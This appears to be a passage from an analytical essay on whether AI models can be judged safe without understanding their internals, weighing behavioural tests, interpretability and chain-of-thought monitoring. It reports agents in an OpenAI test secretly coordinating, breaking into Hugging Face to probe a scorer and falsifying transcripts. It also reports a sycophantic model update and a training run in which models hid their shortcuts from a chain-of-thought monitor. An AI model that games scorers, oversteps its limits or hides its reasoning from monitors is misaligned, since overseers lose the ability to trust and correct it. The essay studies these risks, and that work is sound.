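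Altman went further in an interview published on 15 September. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with what they intend. He described the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. Requiring a safety case was a change from Geneva, where he had answered Thompson's question about releases with reassurance. He did not make understanding a model's internals a separate condition, although a safety case might well need some of that understanding.

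### The talks with Goodfire

The most striking sign of renewed interest in interpretability is OpenAI's pursuit of a deal with Goodfire, a startup that counts Anthropic among its backers and now employs Cammarata. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the talks in November 2026. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information said the talks were about either an acquisition or a partnership.

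These talks are only reported, and exploring a purchase is a much smaller commitment than making one. But if the report is right, OpenAI's leaders were considering paying billions of dollars for expertise in interpretability, which Altman had said in Geneva was unsolved. The timing suggests they were interested because the breaches had left OpenAI with behaviour it urgently needed to explain.

The confirmed agreement is more modest than an acquisition. In mid-November, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. These outside organisations examine OpenAI's work from within. Each agrees a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Buying Goodfire would have given OpenAI more interpretability researchers, but it would also have made one of its outside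 assessors part of the company.

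## Whether a model can be judged safe without knowing how it works

Thompson's question in Geneva implied that a company shouldn't release a more powerful model without understanding what happens inside it. Altman's reply implied that a company can learn enough from how its models behave to judge whether they are safe. A fair amount of evidence on both positions has appeared in the two and a half years since.

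### Trusting people and trusting models

Altman's comparison with the brain is better than it first sounds. Passengers trust pilots without brain scans because the airline has watched them fly in a simulator and they can explain their decisions afterwards. Medicine works in much the same way. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, well over a century before anyone had a good account of how it works.

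Developers can also test a model in ways that no airline could test a pilot. They can put it in the same situation a thousand times, reset it after each attempt and change a single word to see what difference that makes. Altman said in Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* that people could understand these systems "in important ways", even if fully understanding them might not be feasible. He thought developers would learn the rest by releasing systems gradually. He told Thompson that "society does not work on a whiteboard in theory", so developers have to put a system into use and watch what happens.

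But passengers know a lot about pilots beyond how they perform in a simulator. A pilot wants to get home alive, has grown up among people and has a licence to lose. Because pilots have the same kind of mind as we do, we can guess fairly well from their good conduct in a test how they will act in situations nobody tested. A model may have passed the same test for a reason that would never occur to a person, just as Llama seems to have compared 9.11 and 9.9 partly as Bible verses.

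Altman more or less conceded this a few minutes after making the comparison. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said it was a mistake to assume that these systems think like humans, and that he tried to think of AI as "an alien intelligence". That is sensible advice, but it undermines the brain comparison. If the intelligence is alien, we can infer less about what it will do next from its record of following rules than we could from a person's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), makes the same point at greater length in *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that we cannot assume a machine will follow human principles, or apply them to new situations as a person would.

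A track record is also weaker evidence for a model than for a pilot. A pilot with 10,000 hours of experience brings it to the next flight, but GPT-4's record doesn't carry over to its successors. Nobody can sue or dismiss a model either, so the company has to answer for it, and outsiders need some way to check the company's answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes one proposal, in which outside researchers would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would fix the cause. Accident investigators already do something similar for air travel.

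If Anyone Builds It also objects that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than the researchers know about their AIs, even though the researchers can read out every activation. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Altman's point that we trust people without using neuroscience.

### Amodei's case for looking inside, and Nanda's doubts

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, is the best-known argument that understanding must catch up with capability. Amodei accepts that developers can look for dangerous tendencies by interacting with a model, as Anthropic does. But he argues that this works worst for deceit, because a deceptive model would behave well when someone was checking. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where you might learn something from the answer but wouldn't rely on it.

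Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power regardless of what the model said. Training rewards a model for appearing aligned, so developers need a check that the model has not been trained to pass, which he compares to an exam it has not studied for. He warns developers to be very hesitant about training a model on the scan's results, because it might learn to look good on the scan.

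Anthropic had tried this on a small scale. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise suggests that such tools help, but it doesn't show that they are necessary for finding the flaw.

The most worrying part of Amodei's essay is its dates. He bet that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, so by some time between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. On those estimates, the scan could arrive three to nine years after the AI. Anthropic set itself a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which is now only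 weeks away. But the international panel that reviewed the field in February 2026 did not find existing methods reliable enough to detect deception.

Amodei shared Thompson's worry but did not call for a halt, the conclusion Thompson had put to Altman. He proposed more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. The export limits might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. At the time, he was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down for safety.

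Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that interpretability will ever be good enough to detect deception reliably. Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that argument holds behavioural testing to a standard that interpretability would fail too. Signs of deception are important evidence, but a tool that finds none may have missed them, and Nanda doesn't know whether you would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. One commenter on the post added that the best existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they cover.

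Nanda proposes combining imperfect checks instead. If behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, an internal check misses three in ten, and the two fail independently, a dangerous model gets past both only 3% of the time. The weaker check therefore removes 70% of the risk left by the tests. But Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and this combination catches only 97% of dangerous models. The failures may not be independent either, since a model capable of fooling the tests might also be better at avoiding detection by the internal check.

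Another reply to Nanda gave a good reason to still look inside a model. Companies work hard on what a chatbot says, so it may learn to say nice things regardless of what is happening inside it. Its internals may then be a more reliable guide than its words. Nanda agreed in principle, but he has since become even less hopeful about the field. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". If he is right, waiting for full understanding before releasing a model might mean never releasing it.

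### What tests have missed

Altman told Thompson that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized". Eleven months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

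The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI overruled the testers and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

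The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Altman could fairly cite this episode as support for gradual release. People noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI reversed the update and promised to test for sycophancy from then on. Testers gave the earliest warning after talking to the model, without examining its internals. But the episode also shows that a fault can improve a model's score, since users in the trial presumably liked the update partly because it flattered them. This is a mild form of the problem Amodei described with deceit, where the behaviour you are looking for interferes with the measurement.

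Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with the right test. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will find nothing about 90% of the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawal, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, a model with that failure rate would do the dangerous thing about 50,000 times a week. Developers can reduce this problem by testing more, provided the test conversations resemble the real ones.

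The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much more serious surprise. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models by running tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

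An unintended flaw in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

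METR's figures are approximate because its three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The main finding hardly depends on the exact numbers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". If it surprised someone who studies AI misbehaviour professionally, it is hard to argue that the behaviour of these systems was well characterised.

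Altman was talking about the chatbots of 2024, which mostly answered questions and did not work together for days. His claim may have been roughly right about them.

Pachocki points out that the agents did not trick people into helping them, but ignored other boundaries that followed from the same values. Someone who refused on principle to trick an employee out of a password would probably also see what was wrong with breaking in. The agents had learned one rule without learning to extend it, and they would have passed a test of that rule alone.

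Tests have since produced more encouraging results. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. The test has 25 scenarios, and the tester runs each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is useful to know, and Gray Swan found it without having to examine either model's internal workings.

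*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered the same results, and the inference in its title is reasonable. Good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the model may not behave well when a lot is at stake. It may also know that it is being tested. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

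### Whether a model can explain itself

Altman told Thompson that we can ask people why they think something. Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is weak evidence because, like a person, it can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A model's chain of thought is better evidence because the model uses that text to work out the answer. Nanda argues that on tasks near the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down the important steps.

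In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only the model's actions. Altman's argument looked strong at this point, because a weaker model could supervise a stronger one by reading its reasoning, without any knowledge of neurons.

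Judging a model's safety by reading its written reasoning only works while the model has no reason to hide anything there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the chain of thought. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

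*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from the report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in cheating-related words.

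The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning still had some value. The result also comes from one small run, and developers can avoid this particular mistake by keeping such penalties away from the reasoning. But it shows that training can change a model's explanation without improving its behaviour, which makes it hard to treat the explanation as independent evidence.

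Cheng also noticed that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for that ability existed yet. A model with this ability could in principle leave out whatever a monitor was looking for, although Cheng doesn't say that Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

OpenAI had tried to avoid Google's problem from the start. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning product mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look good, and it has tried not to train on the reasoning since. He calls monitoring this reasoning OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models are aligned, but says OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are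 also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a response also titled *An Alien Mind*, wrote that leaked details of Astra's design had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was, though he still found it alarming. Pachocki is more hopeful. He suggests, among other remedies, combining the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. That brings OpenAI partway back to what Altman told Collison he wanted in 2023.

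### Whether ignorance is a reason to wait

Pachocki's essay, published on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released Astra, is the closest anyone inside the company has come to properly answering Thompson. He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but that they cannot describe its overall behaviour in a way people can fully understand. There is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to unfamiliar situations, and he doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore depend on checking the results, and their main way of checking is getting weaker.

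He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Pachocki's position is more careful than the one in Thompson's question. He asks companies to have good grounds for confidence before going further, and behavioural tests or readable reasoning could supply those grounds without a full understanding of the model if they worked well enough. On this view, not knowing how a model works internally is a reason to wait when the other evidence is too weak to make up for it. The argument for delay therefore gets stronger as models learn to recognise tests and to reason without writing their reasoning down.

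Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to secure the most important ones with the best models available. Defenders will later need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. If careful developers stopped and others did not, defenders might face stronger systems than their own.

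The argument has real force, but it calls for "powerful, aligned AI", and it is unclear whether anyone can tell that a powerful AI is aligned. Misjudging an agent with access to a power grid would be much worse than misjudging a chatbot. The argument also better supports supplying strong models to selected defenders, under close supervision, than releasing them to everybody. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

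Another of his reasons not to stop altogether is that progress on safety has often come from progress on capability. RLHF was central to training the early assistants, and nobody could monitor chains of thought until reasoning models produced them. That history is a good argument against a permanent halt, but it doesn't show that companies have to move as fast as they can.

Thompson asked only about releasing models, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests this was too narrow. The agents were in OpenAI's own test, and some ran on an internal model. Not releasing that model would have done nothing to prevent the attack. A company that takes Pachocki's warning seriously would have to decide how much evidence it needs before it trains a stronger model or lets one run as an agent in its own systems. Altman's case for gradual release doesn't help much with that decision, because a company can learn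 from the public's use of a model only after it has built and tested it.
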